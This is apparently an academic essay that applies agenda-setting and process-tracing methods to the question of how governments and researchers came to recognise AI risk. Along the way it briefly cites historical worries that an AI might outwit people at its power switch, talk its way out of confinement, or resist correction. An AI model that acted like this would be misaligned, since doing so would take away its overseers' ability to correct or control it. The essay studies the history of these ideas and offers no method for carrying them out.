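In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could endanger humanity, and proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. An article does not count as a policy window, but the US government was just starting a national nanotechnology programme, which opened one in a related field. Within weeks, critics pointed out that Joy's proposal failed badly on values and cost. Congress still took up the worry behind it. The 2003 law on nanotechnology research listed the technology's possible use in developing AI that exceeds human capacity among the societal concerns that officials should consider. Congress had therefore put something close to AI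 risk into a statute twenty years before the American institute existed. This falls short of recognition because the clause did not lead to a standing body concerned with the control of AI.

The table sets these episodes beside two periods that did end in recognition, one among researchers and one in a government.

| Period and group | Sign of a window | Parts in place | Part missing | Knowable beforehand? |
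|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, British research council | Lighthill's review | Some concern among researchers; a cheap proposal | A receptive decision-maker | Yes, from the review |
| 1983–87, US government | Missile defence programme | Campaigners; a receptive Congress; a rule requiring human decisions | The problem in its AI-risk form | Yes, from the critics' papers |
| 1997, US government | Deep Blue's victory, if it counts | Public interest; a few warnings | A workable proposal, probably | Partly, after a search for proposals |
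| 2000–03, US government | New nanotechnology programme | A famous advocate; a concern that reached the statute book | An acceptable proposal | Yes, from the early objections |
| 2014–15, AI researchers | Rapid progress in neural networks | Bostrom's book; a research agenda; organised advocates; donors | None obvious | Only partly, because the main evidence of the mood is the open letter itself |
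| 2022–23, British government | New prime minister, then ChatGPT | Public alarm; early methods for testing models; a willing prime minister | None obvious | Only partly, because nobody knew whether an institute could test models usefully |

The prediction about the policy stream fits the four failures rather poorly. A shortage of workable proposals may account for 1997 and 2000, but in 1973 and 1983 proposals existed and something else was missing. The framework therefore needs three different explanations for four failures, which makes the long delay largely a series of separate accidents.

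The letter that leading researchers signed in 2015 mainly asked for more research. If that counts as a solution, so should Good's 1973 call for an association to do the research. A defender could fairly reply that Good's association was only a place to discuss the danger, but by that standard the 2015 letter would not count as a solution either.

The successes in the table also have a weakness, because the open letter of 2015 is both the evidence that the mood among researchers was favourable and the outcome to be explained. A change of prime minister is a cleaner sign, since it can be recorded without knowing what happened later. Rishi Sunak took office in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. But Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss had also taken office after *Superintelligence* came out, and none of them founded an AI safety institute, so a new prime minister was not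 enough.

Even if the codes matched the outcome in all six periods, this would be weak evidence for the account. If a researcher coded two periods as complete and the codes were unrelated to the outcomes, there would still be a one in fifteen chance that those two were the two successes. This calculation also assumes that the coder did not know how each episode ended, which is hard to arrange for a well-known episode such as Deep Blue.

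As with the early warnings, choosing windows by a rule would be fairer than relying on the ones people remember. The White House changed party ten times between 1953 and 2021, and by the guidelines' rule each change opened a political window. The American institute came nearly three years after the last of them. To explain the other nine, a researcher has to say which part was missing each time. Years such as 1961 and 1993, when nobody remembers anything relevant happening, are therefore a much harder test of the account than the famous ones.

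Comparing AI risk with another danger from computers would also help. In July 1973, the year of Lighthill's review, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair practice for computerised personal records. Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of 1974, after the Watergate scandal had made government files on citizens a political issue. The framework fits this case well, because a proposal was ready when the scandal opened a policy window and Congress was willing to act. But a simpler explanation also fits the comparison, since computerised records already existed in 1973 and machines more capable than people did not. In a fair test, coders would read documents on several such dangers, with the later history removed, and predict which ones reached the agenda within five years.

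### Two studies of AI policy

Researchers have begun to apply agenda-setting theory to AI policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used the multiple streams framework to analyse 63 documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its AI website as key strategy papers. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for problems, solutions, indicators and focusing events (events that draw attention to a problem).

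Nearly 96% of the focusing events that the documents mentioned were "traditional" ones, such as technical advances, games, and military or geopolitical developments. The rest were scandals and protests. Because Schiff also counted expert concerns as traditional, this figure does not by itself show that warnings from experts were absent. But the well-publicised fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present" in the documents. So by 2020, newspapers had been reporting warnings from famous people for years, but the officials who wrote American AI strategy had barely taken them up.

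At least one document, the National Science and Technology Council's report of October 2016, discussed fears of superintelligent machines and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. This is the sort of evidence needed under the guidelines, because it records what officials thought at the time. It suggests that the problem stream in Washington was not ready in 2016 because officials disagreed with the argument, which they had plainly heard.

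Schiff also found that ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents but was the dominant theme in only 12. Schiff used Kingdon's tests for proposals to offer two explanations for why some ethical concerns did not turn into policy. Either officials lacked technically feasible solutions, or the available solutions clashed with American values. The Commerce Department's plan for AI standards (2019) supports the first explanation, because it expressed doubt that the science was yet good enough for standards on ethical matters. Both explanations are reasonable, but Schiff proposed them after coding the documents. Schiff did write down rival predictions, which most studies in this tradition do not, but they set an economic view of technology policy against a socially minded one. The multiple streams framework is compatible with either view, so no result could have counted against it.

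The study has other limits as evidence about AI risk. Schiff coded the documents alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. Most of the documents came from the executive branch. Loss of control had no category of its own and would have been split among headings such as safety and value alignment. Because every document is about AI strategy, the sample cannot show how AI first reached the agenda.

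The study is most valuable as a baseline, because Schiff finished the coding before the American institute opened in late 2023 and so could not have been influenced by that outcome. Someone could now code the federal documents of 2021 and 2022 in the same way, with a category for loss of control. This would show whether workable proposals appeared before officials began to treat loss of control as a problem, as the stricter version of Kingdon's theory requires.

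In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that the British government changed its approach to AI just after the release of ChatGPT and similar systems in late 2022 and early 2023, in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. For the problem stream, this supports the view that policymakers act on a problem as somebody has framed it, and that the frame in this case was existential danger, although the same systems also raised familiar worries about jobs and copyright.

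But Cheung's case cannot separate the effect of framing from the effect of capability. The systems that prompted the talk of crisis were also much more capable than anything the public had used before, and framing and capability both changed within a few months.

Comparing countries could separate them, because people in most rich countries could use the same chatbots in the same months. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* compares three international responses from this period: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and the British summit. In all three, somebody acted. It would be more informative to study governments whose officials used ChatGPT and read the same warnings but founded nothing. If their newspapers were as alarmed as Britain's and they had suitable proposals available, the difference should lie in the politics stream, and a researcher could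 look for it by checking who was in office and what they had already promised.

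## Stating the epistemic community account so that it can fail

Governments that heard the same warnings in 2023 differed in who was in office and in which experts they could call on. In Haas's theory, experts are a cause of what governments do. The theory is easy to confirm by accident. A historian notices that Britain founded an institute, looks for the people who had argued for one, finds that they knew each other and agreed about a good deal, calls them an epistemic community, and uses the community to explain the institute. But the historian would not have looked for the group if Britain had founded nothing, and the study would leave out any group that argued just as well for something that never happened.

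Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, takes a similar shortcut on a small scale. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy with a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Frazier reads the section as a sign of the AI safety community's political influence. The senators may well have taken their concerns from that community, but they could also have taken them from the news, their voters or the AI companies. The section could have been the same in any of these cases, so it can't establish where the concerns came from.

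The theory is usually applied loosely. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, traced 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's article. Few identified a community by its four shared elements (values, causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim). Most used the term as a metaphor for any experts who advise on policy. This is partly because members can be hard to find and may not want to discuss their values with a stranger.

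### Identifying the members first

The closing pages of Haas's 1992 article had already described a way to test the account. A researcher identifies the community's members, establishes their values and causal beliefs, and traces their influence on decision-makers at several points in time. The researcher then names credible outcomes that this influence ruled out, and tests other explanations for what the decision-makers did. Early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures are good evidence of members' beliefs. Haas also wanted researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the years before, during and after its activity.

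One of Haas's suggestions for identifying members of an epistemic community reintroduces the circularity. He wrote that members may be among the experts who brief diplomats or whose names recur on delegation lists for intergovernmental meetings. Governments already listen to these experts, so a list compiled this way leaves out every expert whom governments ignored. Using the guest list of the Bletchley Park summit to identify the members of an AI risk community would be the same mistake.

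A safer rule uses only documents that predate the outcome. A researcher explaining why governments recognised AI risk in 2023 could set the cutoff at the end of 2019. Anyone who had published at least two pieces on loss of control by then, and had cited, thanked or written with another such author, would be a candidate. The list would include people who later lost interest and people who never met an official.

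Coders who don't know what became of the candidates would then read the candidates' texts for the four elements. They need a threshold, such as three-quarters of the candidates expressing the same belief, and beliefs that somebody might reject. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so agreeing on that doesn't distinguish a community from the public. The view that a small chance of extinction deserves more effort than frequent lesser harms is more useful, because many people disagree with it. Similarly, "AI could be dangerous" is too broad to count as a causal belief, but "a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal will resist correction" is specific enough.

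With these choices made, the account can fail in at least three ways:

- A government recognises AI risk before any such community has reached its officials, perhaps because its own staff worked out the argument.
- A government acts after hearing from the community, but its documents adopt somebody else's diagnosis.
- Governments that the community reached act no sooner than similar governments that it did not reach.

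### The Mediterranean comparison

One of Haas's own cases comes fairly close to this standard. In the mid-1970s, the countries around the Mediterranean negotiated an action plan against the sea's pollution. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas asked why governments complied with it. He found that the plan had empowered a group of experts, who then turned their governments towards new objectives. The experts worked as a coalition across borders, and national policies converged.

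The case is strong because many governments had signed up to the same plan for the same sea, while the experts' place in government varied between countries and over time. Algeria's government at first saw pollution control as a threat to its economic development, but came to support it after environmental specialists had gained posts in the administration. If policy changes in the countries where experts gain posts, and changes after they gain them, it is harder to argue that the experts had no influence.

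The case's main weakness as a study of agendas is that the experts got their power from a plan governments had already adopted. It therefore explains how governments carried out a commitment better than it explains how pollution got onto the agenda. Similarly, for AI risk, a study of what experts did inside the British and American institutes after 2023 would not explain why either country founded its institute.

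Alternatively, governments already inclined to clean up the sea may have been the ones that let specialists into their ministries. Following one country over time partly deals with this, because a constant inclination can't explain a change of policy. But a new minister who cared about the coast might both hire the specialists and change the policy.

Researchers also disagree about how well the plan worked. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous because the answer depends on the viewpoint taken. Governments can adopt similar rules without making the water cleaner. The disagreement matters less for AI risk as long as the outcome being explained is attention, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that a community had made AI safer.

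Dunlop reviews two more general criticisms. The first comes from James Sebenius, a negotiation specialist, who argued in the same special issue as Haas that an expert group starts with a "natural coalition" of believers and has to bargain its way to a "winning coalition". On this view, the group's allies may supply most of the influence and may have interests of their own. The second concerns rival experts. In Dunlop's studies of cattle growth hormones, European and American expert communities interpreted the same evidence differently, and their interpretations served to justify different policies. If every government can find experts who agree with it, expert advice may explain very little about the policies governments choose. The best check is whether a government held its position before it took the advice.

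### Good's proposal of 1970

A few years before the Mediterranean plan, Good proposed an association that might have grown into a community of the same kind. His paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers*, appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Good raised the subject of the ultraintelligent machine mainly because he hoped that safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, he asked only for an association to consider the matter. The abstract goes slightly further and describes an association for dealing with the dangers.

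Good was a well-known statistician with a causal belief and a modest policy aim, but an epistemic community needs more than one person, and the passage names no prospective members, host or budget. The proposal appeared in a new environmental journal, where AI researchers were unlikely to come across it, and later authors seem to have barely cited it before 2012.

To show that no community formed, a historian has to say what one would have left behind by 1980. Reasonable candidates are an entry in a directory of learned societies, a newsletter, a recurring meeting, a jointly signed paper and letters inviting people to join. Suppose that a real community had only an even chance of leaving each of these five traces. If the chances were independent, it would leave none of them with probability

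(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

or about 3%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a circle of friends who disliked paperwork might leave no newsletter, no directory entry and no minutes all at once. Letters are therefore the most important place to look. A list of a dozen people who had agreed to join Good's association and kept in touch afterwards would be enough to reopen the question.

Some of the early authors were connected. Turing and Good had worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which closely follows the opening of Good's 1965 paper. But the authors in Muehlhauser's timeline drew very different conclusions about what to do, as six of the entries show.

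| Text | What the author expected | What followed for action |
|---|---|---|
| Cade, 1966 | Nations would hand decisions to machines for fear of rivals | Little, since the process looked inevitable |
| Good, 1970 | A machine might outwit the people at its power switch | An association to discuss safeguards |
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | A machine might save people or make them redundant | Little, since prediction was nearly hopeless |
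| Good, 1982 | Philosophers were nowhere near settling ethics | Perhaps build the machine first, then ask it |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines threatened humanity but could help its culture survive other disasters | Press ahead |
| Vinge, 1993 | A superhuman machine would talk its way out of confinement | Do not rely on confinement |

Good's own advice changed between 1970 and 1982. The writers did not clearly share values either. In his 1970 paper, Good considers a world in which unconscious machines have replaced people, gives it a value of zero, and ranks it above societies in which most people live in misery. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought a culture had to grow quickly to survive, even if its machines endangered the people in it. Someone who regards human extinction as the worst outcome could not easily have joined a campaign with either of them. The writers also lacked a shared standard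 of proof, because they had no agreed way to show that an argument about future machines was wrong.

On this evidence, the early authors fail Haas's test on values and policy aims, and probably on standards of proof. They come closest to meeting it on causal beliefs. The most likely exception before 2000 is the Extropians' mailing list, launched in 1991, which can't be ruled out until somebody reads its archive.

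The absence of a community fits Haas's theory, since there was no recognition for a community to cause. This is weak support, though, because the capability account also predicts no recognition while machines are feeble. Haas also expected officials to seek out experts when a crisis or a failed policy left them uncertain, and no official before 2000 had much reason to feel uncertain about superhuman machines. The theory can therefore explain the lack of recognition even if a historian does find a community, by attributing it to a lack of demand for experts rather than a lack of experts.

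The Mediterranean case suggests why a community may have failed to form. Marine scientists could sample polluted water and compare results between laboratories, which gave them shared standards of proof. Good had only an argument about a machine that did not exist. If expert communities form only when there is something to measure, this one failed to form because the machines were too weak to provide anything to measure. The community account would then be one step within the capability account, and a historian could not treat the two as rivals for this period.

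### Expertise outside the universities

Organised groups existed after 2000, but it is doubtful that they had the recognised expertise in Haas's definition. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field of alignment, which tries to make AI follow human values, to Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many leading researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped persuade them to join the field.

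Recognition from academics came much later. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone who is trying to recruit you to a religion. Many alignment researchers published on their own websites instead of in journals. One of these, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field, though the article is not flattering to it.

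Haas's definition does not settle who has to do the recognising, and the theory changes a great deal with the answer.

Suppose that a group counts as an epistemic community only if AI researchers recognise its expertise. The Singularity Institute then falls short for most of its first fifteen years. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but in philosophy. The theory would not cover the groups that kept the subject alive between 2000 and 2014, and Kingdon's term, policy entrepreneurs, would suit them better. AI researchers can hardly accept anyone as an expert on AI risk until they accept AI risk as a subject, so the proposed cause and the outcome are almost the same event. Haas's theory therefore can't explain recognition among AI researchers, where most of the delay occurred.

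If recognition by donors or fellow members is enough, almost any organised group with money qualifies. Haas required recognition in order to exclude such groups, so this reading protects the theory by dropping part of its definition.

Recognition by officials is the most workable reading. A researcher can count invitations to testify, advisory appointments and commissioned reports between 2015 and 2022, before either institute existed. If a government founded an institute without any such contact, the account would fail in that case. This version covers only governments and only the last decade or so.

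A group with recognised experts might still disagree too much to qualify as an epistemic community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many of them thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but McLean found more opposition to such standard views than expected. Under a three-quarters threshold, five dissenters among the 17 would make the group fail on causal beliefs. Seventeen people are too few to settle the matter, and the field had taken in many newcomers by 2024, so texts written before 2020 might show more agreement.

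### What present-day studies add

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the fullest description of the current community in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". The groups share an interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly in deciding what to do now) and existential risk.

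*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography in which researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. An announcement by Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) lists the four sites they analysed: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers found that close-knit networks and shared jargon help the community gain influence. They also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk all thinking alike.

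Ahmed and colleagues' study is good evidence that a community exists and of how it recruits and holds together, which is what they set out to learn. It is weaker evidence for Haas's theory because they define an epistemic community more broadly, as a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Haas also requires shared causal beliefs, a policy aim and recognised expertise. A group can easily meet the broader definition without meeting the stricter one, so the study does not prove that Haas's conditions held. Ahmed and colleagues also chose the community after its ideas had reached the mainstream, which is reasonable for an ethnography but repeats the selection problem for anyone studying causes.

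Career advice may be the most useful of the four sites for a causal test, because the jobs people take can be dated. Haas thought that experts gain influence by occupying positions in advisory and regulatory bodies. Transformer gives the example of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later headed safety at the American institute. He took that post in 2024, after the government had founded the institute, so his appointment can't explain why it was founded, though it may help explain its later work. A list of community members who worked in or advised governments before ChatGPT appeared would be much more informative.

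Other researchers have measured the community by who writes papers with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They dropped everyone with only one paper and measured how far safety researchers were separated from ethics researchers in the network of the remaining 4,564 authors.

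Roytburg and Miller's headline measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join people in the same category, which was 83.1%. They also counted the co-authorship links separating people, and found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five links. When they shuffled the labels at random and left the network unchanged, the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups are further apart than chance would put them.

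A third measure is only weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people, but the share was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people co-author papers with many others, and only about five percentage points come from the divide. Just over half of the 4,564 authors also had terms from both lists in their papers, so the groups are not completely separate.

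The divide matters for Haas's theory because ethics researchers are a rival group of experts with a different diagnosis. They mostly want governments to deal with bias and other present harms. In the American documents that Schiff coded, which end in 2020, ethics came up far more often than famous people's fears about superintelligent machines. If safety researchers already had good access to officials by then, this finding counts against the idea that governments adopt the diagnosis of the community that reaches them.

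Co-authorship is only a rough guide to shared beliefs. Two people can write a paper together on making image recognition more reliable and disagree about whether machines will escape control. "Safety" in this study also includes such reliability work, so it covers more than AI risk.

The choice of papers also affects the picture. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science doctoral students, maps 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom belong to one connected network. The students nevertheless see the field as more of a "trading zone" than a unified whole, with universities, companies and non-profits exchanging knowledge and money but remaining independent. They wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, so they chose them by hand, starting from landmark works and checking them against reading lists. Commenters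 objected that 200 papers was a narrow base, and one estimated that adding the output of several training programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The bigger problem for a historian is that a canon consists of work that succeeded. It leaves out groups whose papers have been forgotten, so the map can't show whether well-connected groups did better than others.

### Adding dates to the network

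Neither map can show that the network caused recognition. Once a subject becomes respectable, students choose it, funders pay for it and established researchers start collaborating on it. We would therefore expect a dense network in 2025 whether the community caused recognition or recognition created most of the community. Roytburg and Miller combine six years in a single network, so a partnership formed in 2024 counts the same as one formed in 2020. Their data also begin five years after the open letter of 2015.

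A separate network for each year would at least put the events in order. One simple measure is

C(t) = authors in the largest connected group in year *t* ÷ all authors on AI risk in year *t*

The community account predicts that C(t) was already high and members were already advising officials before governments recognised the danger. If the authors were still scattered in 2022 and came together only in 2024, that would count strongly against the account. The opposite result would support the account but not prove it, because progress in neural networks might have produced both the community and the governments' interest. Separating the community's influence from the effect of that progress would still require Haas's comparison between countries.

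The published version of Roytburg and Miller's study counts 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020, 938 in 2022 and 1,871 in 2024. This combined literature grew by 84% in the two years that ended about a month after ChatGPT's release, and by 99% in the next two, so ChatGPT did not start the growth. But the totals include ethics papers, and the conferences themselves were expanding, so the figures show little about AI risk until the safety papers are counted separately and compared with all conference papers each year. The code and filtered data are public, so separating the safety papers and drawing the yearly networks should not take long.

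Studying earlier decades requires different evidence. Turing, Wiener and Good each published their warnings alone, so a co-authorship network of those warnings would show no links between them, even though Turing and Good had worked together. Acknowledgements, invitations and attendance lists would reveal more of these ties. They would also be a fairer way to study the years from 2000 to 2014, when much of the writing on AI risk appeared on websites and in reports outside conference proceedings.

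## Setting rival explanations against each other

Even if the yearly networks matched Haas's theory exactly, with a close-knit community already advising ministers by 2022, someone could accept this and still think that ChatGPT alone frightened governments. A finding supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first than under the second. A historian therefore has to state the rival explanations as carefully as the two theories.

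### Capability, interest and the null account

According to the capability account, recognition rose because AI systems became visibly more powerful. Writers seldom argue for this at length, perhaps because it seems too obvious, and mostly mention it in introductions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) begin *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers, by observing that a once-niche debate has moved to the centre of public discussion as AI has advanced. Cheung (2024) notes in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that the new systems surprised even some experts and added to the debate about regulation.

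The account explains the early silence more easily than the fall in official interest after 2023. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* notes that Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, while Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in early 2025, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Public concern may have fallen too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. AI systems did not become less capable in that time. A defender can reply that capability puts an issue on the agenda and ordinary politics then raises or lowers its priority, but this makes politics part of the explanation.

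The interest account holds that recognition rose because companies or funders gained from it. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the case against the companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which covers automated decision-making. In December 1953, tobacco executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives defended themselves differently, by talking about future catastrophes. In spring 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Warnings of extinction made those harms look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction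 warning and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

The dates fit, but Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the benefit and offers no internal documents. The article also says that US government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the National Science and Technology Council's report of that year shows that officials already knew the argument. California's bill SB 1047 also fits the account poorly. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill, which would have imposed safety testing and legal liability on large AI companies. If extinction warnings protected the industry, campaigners were using them against it within about a year. However, the governor rejected the bill, so the companies never had to meet these requirements.

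The other possible explanation is funding. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, partly credit the movement's rise to its close relationship with major donors. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to the Singularity Institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, so he was funding both AI development and warnings about it. This explains little about why the warnings began, because the institute had turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded.

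Some critics mean a gain in influence. Bareis and colleagues report the view that the whole subject is a political manoeuvre by supporters of human enhancement, faster technological progress and longtermism. But if spreading one's own ideas counts as a gain, every campaign serves its campaigners' interests. The account can be proved wrong only if "gain" means something narrower, such as money or lighter regulation.

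On the null account, attention to AI risk grew only because attention to AI grew. In symbols,

R(t) = s × A(t)

where *R* is attention to AI risk in year *t*, *A* is attention to AI of every kind, and the share *s* stays the same. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 2% of newspaper articles about AI mention loss of control every year, while the number of articles about AI rises from 500 to 20,000. Mentions rise from 10 to 400, and nothing is left for a theory of AI risk to explain.

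Hardly anyone seems to defend the null account by name. Campos and Schiff come closest. They say that the movement grew especially as AI attracted more attention and became mainstream after the public took up generative AI, but they also credit donors and technical progress. The null account is worth including because it is easy to refute, since a clear and lasting rise in *s* would be enough.

### Accounts that can be true together

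Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science, and that taking this into account can change what a researcher concludes from the same evidence. Political scientists still often write as if only one explanation could be right.

Most of the accounts of AI risk are compatible. A striking advance in AI can open the window that Kingdon's theory requires, or leave officials unsure enough to consult the experts Haas describes. A company that wants a particular law can be the policy entrepreneur. The post *The current bottleneck is political will* combines two accounts when it says that the AI model Fable 5 opened a brief window of attention. (The post's author discloses running a think tank that does the kind of work the post recommends.) The null account rules out more than the others. It is consistent with better systems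 drawing attention to AI, but not with anything raising the share of that attention that went to loss of control.

Compatible accounts are hard to weigh against each other because evidence for one need not count against another. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends rewriting such accounts until they exclude each other. In its example, a president who breaks a promise to protect domestic industry may believe this is best for voters or may be seeking corrupt gain. A researcher could split this into five explanations, ranging from almost entirely the first motive to almost entirely the second. The labels would then need precise meanings, which are difficult to set.

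Rival explanations of how AI risk came to be recognised can usefully be distinguished by what they imply would have happened if one cause had been absent. The claim that capability was enough can mean that Britain would have founded an institute by 2025 even if no organised community had ever existed. The rival claim, that the community was needed, can mean that Britain would not have done so with the same chatbots alone. Capability matters in both explanations, but they cannot both be true.

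### What each account predicts

In the table, each cell marked "shared" contains the same prediction as another marked cell in its column. Evidence that fits a shared prediction cannot help us choose between the accounts that share it, though it may count against the others.

| Account | Timing | Who moves first | Texts that officials and researchers cite | What private letters say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
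| Capability | Soon after a striking advance (shared) | Researchers who build the strongest systems | Recent technical results (shared) | Writers changed their minds after seeing a system work |
| Interest | When a law threatens companies, or a warning would bring in money | Executives and donors | Statements signed by executives | Writers discuss how a warning would affect regulation or sales |
| Null | In step with attention to AI of every kind | Nobody in particular | The same mix as before, in larger numbers | Writers discuss AI more, and loss of control in proportion |
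| Multiple streams | Soon after a striking advance (shared) or a change of government, if a proposal is ready | Organised advocates (shared) | Recent technical results (shared) and the proposal | Advocates with a finished proposal wait for a good moment |
| Epistemic community | Soon after a striking advance (shared), and earlier where experts have access | Organised advocates (shared) | The community's own publications | Unsure officials ask members what the advance means |

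People argue most about the timing column, but for 2023 it is almost useless for choosing between the accounts. ChatGPT had just appeared, Europe was writing a law, newspapers were covering AI heavily, Britain had a new prime minister and officials were bewildered. Every account in the table predicts recognition under those conditions, including the two that have no mark in their timing cells.

It is more helpful to ask who moved first. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were organising years before the leading companies issued warnings, and Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that only a minority of people at Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes had a background in technical AI research. This fits both political theories better than the simplest capability account, under which the builders of the strongest systems should have worried first. But the institutes' early start does not show that they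 were necessary, because Hinton and Bengio might have reached the same conclusion in 2023 if neither institute had existed.

Each account makes a different prediction about private letters, so letters could do more than any other evidence in the table to show which account is right, if enough of them survive. Letters written after 2019 are weaker evidence, because campaigners may have learned the theory by then. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) recommended that people who wanted to reduce AI risk study policymaking, including the multiple streams framework. A campaigner who wrote in 2022 of waiting for a "policy window" might have been describing the situation or repeating the theory's language. A letter from 2012 that describes the same wait in ordinary words would be better evidence.

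### The four tests

Process tracing is the close study of a single case for clues that fit some explanations better than others. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of clue, each of which tests an explanation differently. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, arranged them by whether an explanation must pass the test to remain acceptable and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Kayser-Bril's argument about the companies can illustrate each kind.

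A **straw in the wind** is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting an explanation. Kayser-Bril claims that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imagined transport system, in 2013 to block a planned high-speed railway in California. If so, one executive had used distraction before, which would make the interest account slightly more believable. It would not help much in judging what the other executives were doing in 2023.

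An explanation must pass a **hoop test** to remain viable, but passing does not prove it. If companies spread warnings about AI in order to weaken regulation, for example, some regulation must have been in prospect. This explanation passes for spring 2023, when the AI Act was being negotiated. It fails for 2005, when the Singularity Institute turned to the dangers of AI, because no comparable law was in prospect.

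A **smoking gun** is evidence that is sufficient but not necessary to confirm an explanation. A company's internal memo from early 2023 proposing extinction warnings to distract European lawmakers would confirm the account for that company. Failing to find one would weaken the account only somewhat, because executives don't write everything down. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed that the story worked than to have held a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel. If so, there may never have been a memo.

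A **doubly decisive** test is both necessary and sufficient, so it confirms one account and eliminates the others. A complete record of why a company issued its warning might provide such a test, if every participant had been candid. Collier adds that social scientists can rarely eliminate an explanation for good.

The tests are easy to remember but slightly oversimplified. Collier warned against applying the categories rigidly, because the same clue can be a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what the researcher already knows. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories altogether, because they think evidence differs in strength, not in kind. They point to a textbook example of a smoking gun that was only four times as likely if the favoured explanation was true as if it was false, which makes it fairly weak evidence.

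### Putting numbers on a clue

Their alternative uses Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly someone favours one account over another before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favour it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the first account is true, divided by how probable it is if the second is true. To judge this ratio, Fairfield and Charman advise imagining in turn that each account is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be.

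They also insist on naming a specific rival explanation. "Capability was enough" is specific enough to let us estimate how probable a letter would be if it were true, but "the community was not needed" covers too many different histories for anyone to do that.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A historian thinks the explanation that capability was enough is twice as likely as the explanation that the community was needed, so the prior odds that the community was needed are 1/2. The historian then finds two pieces of evidence about the British institute.

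| Invented evidence | Probability if the community was needed | Probability if capability was enough | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
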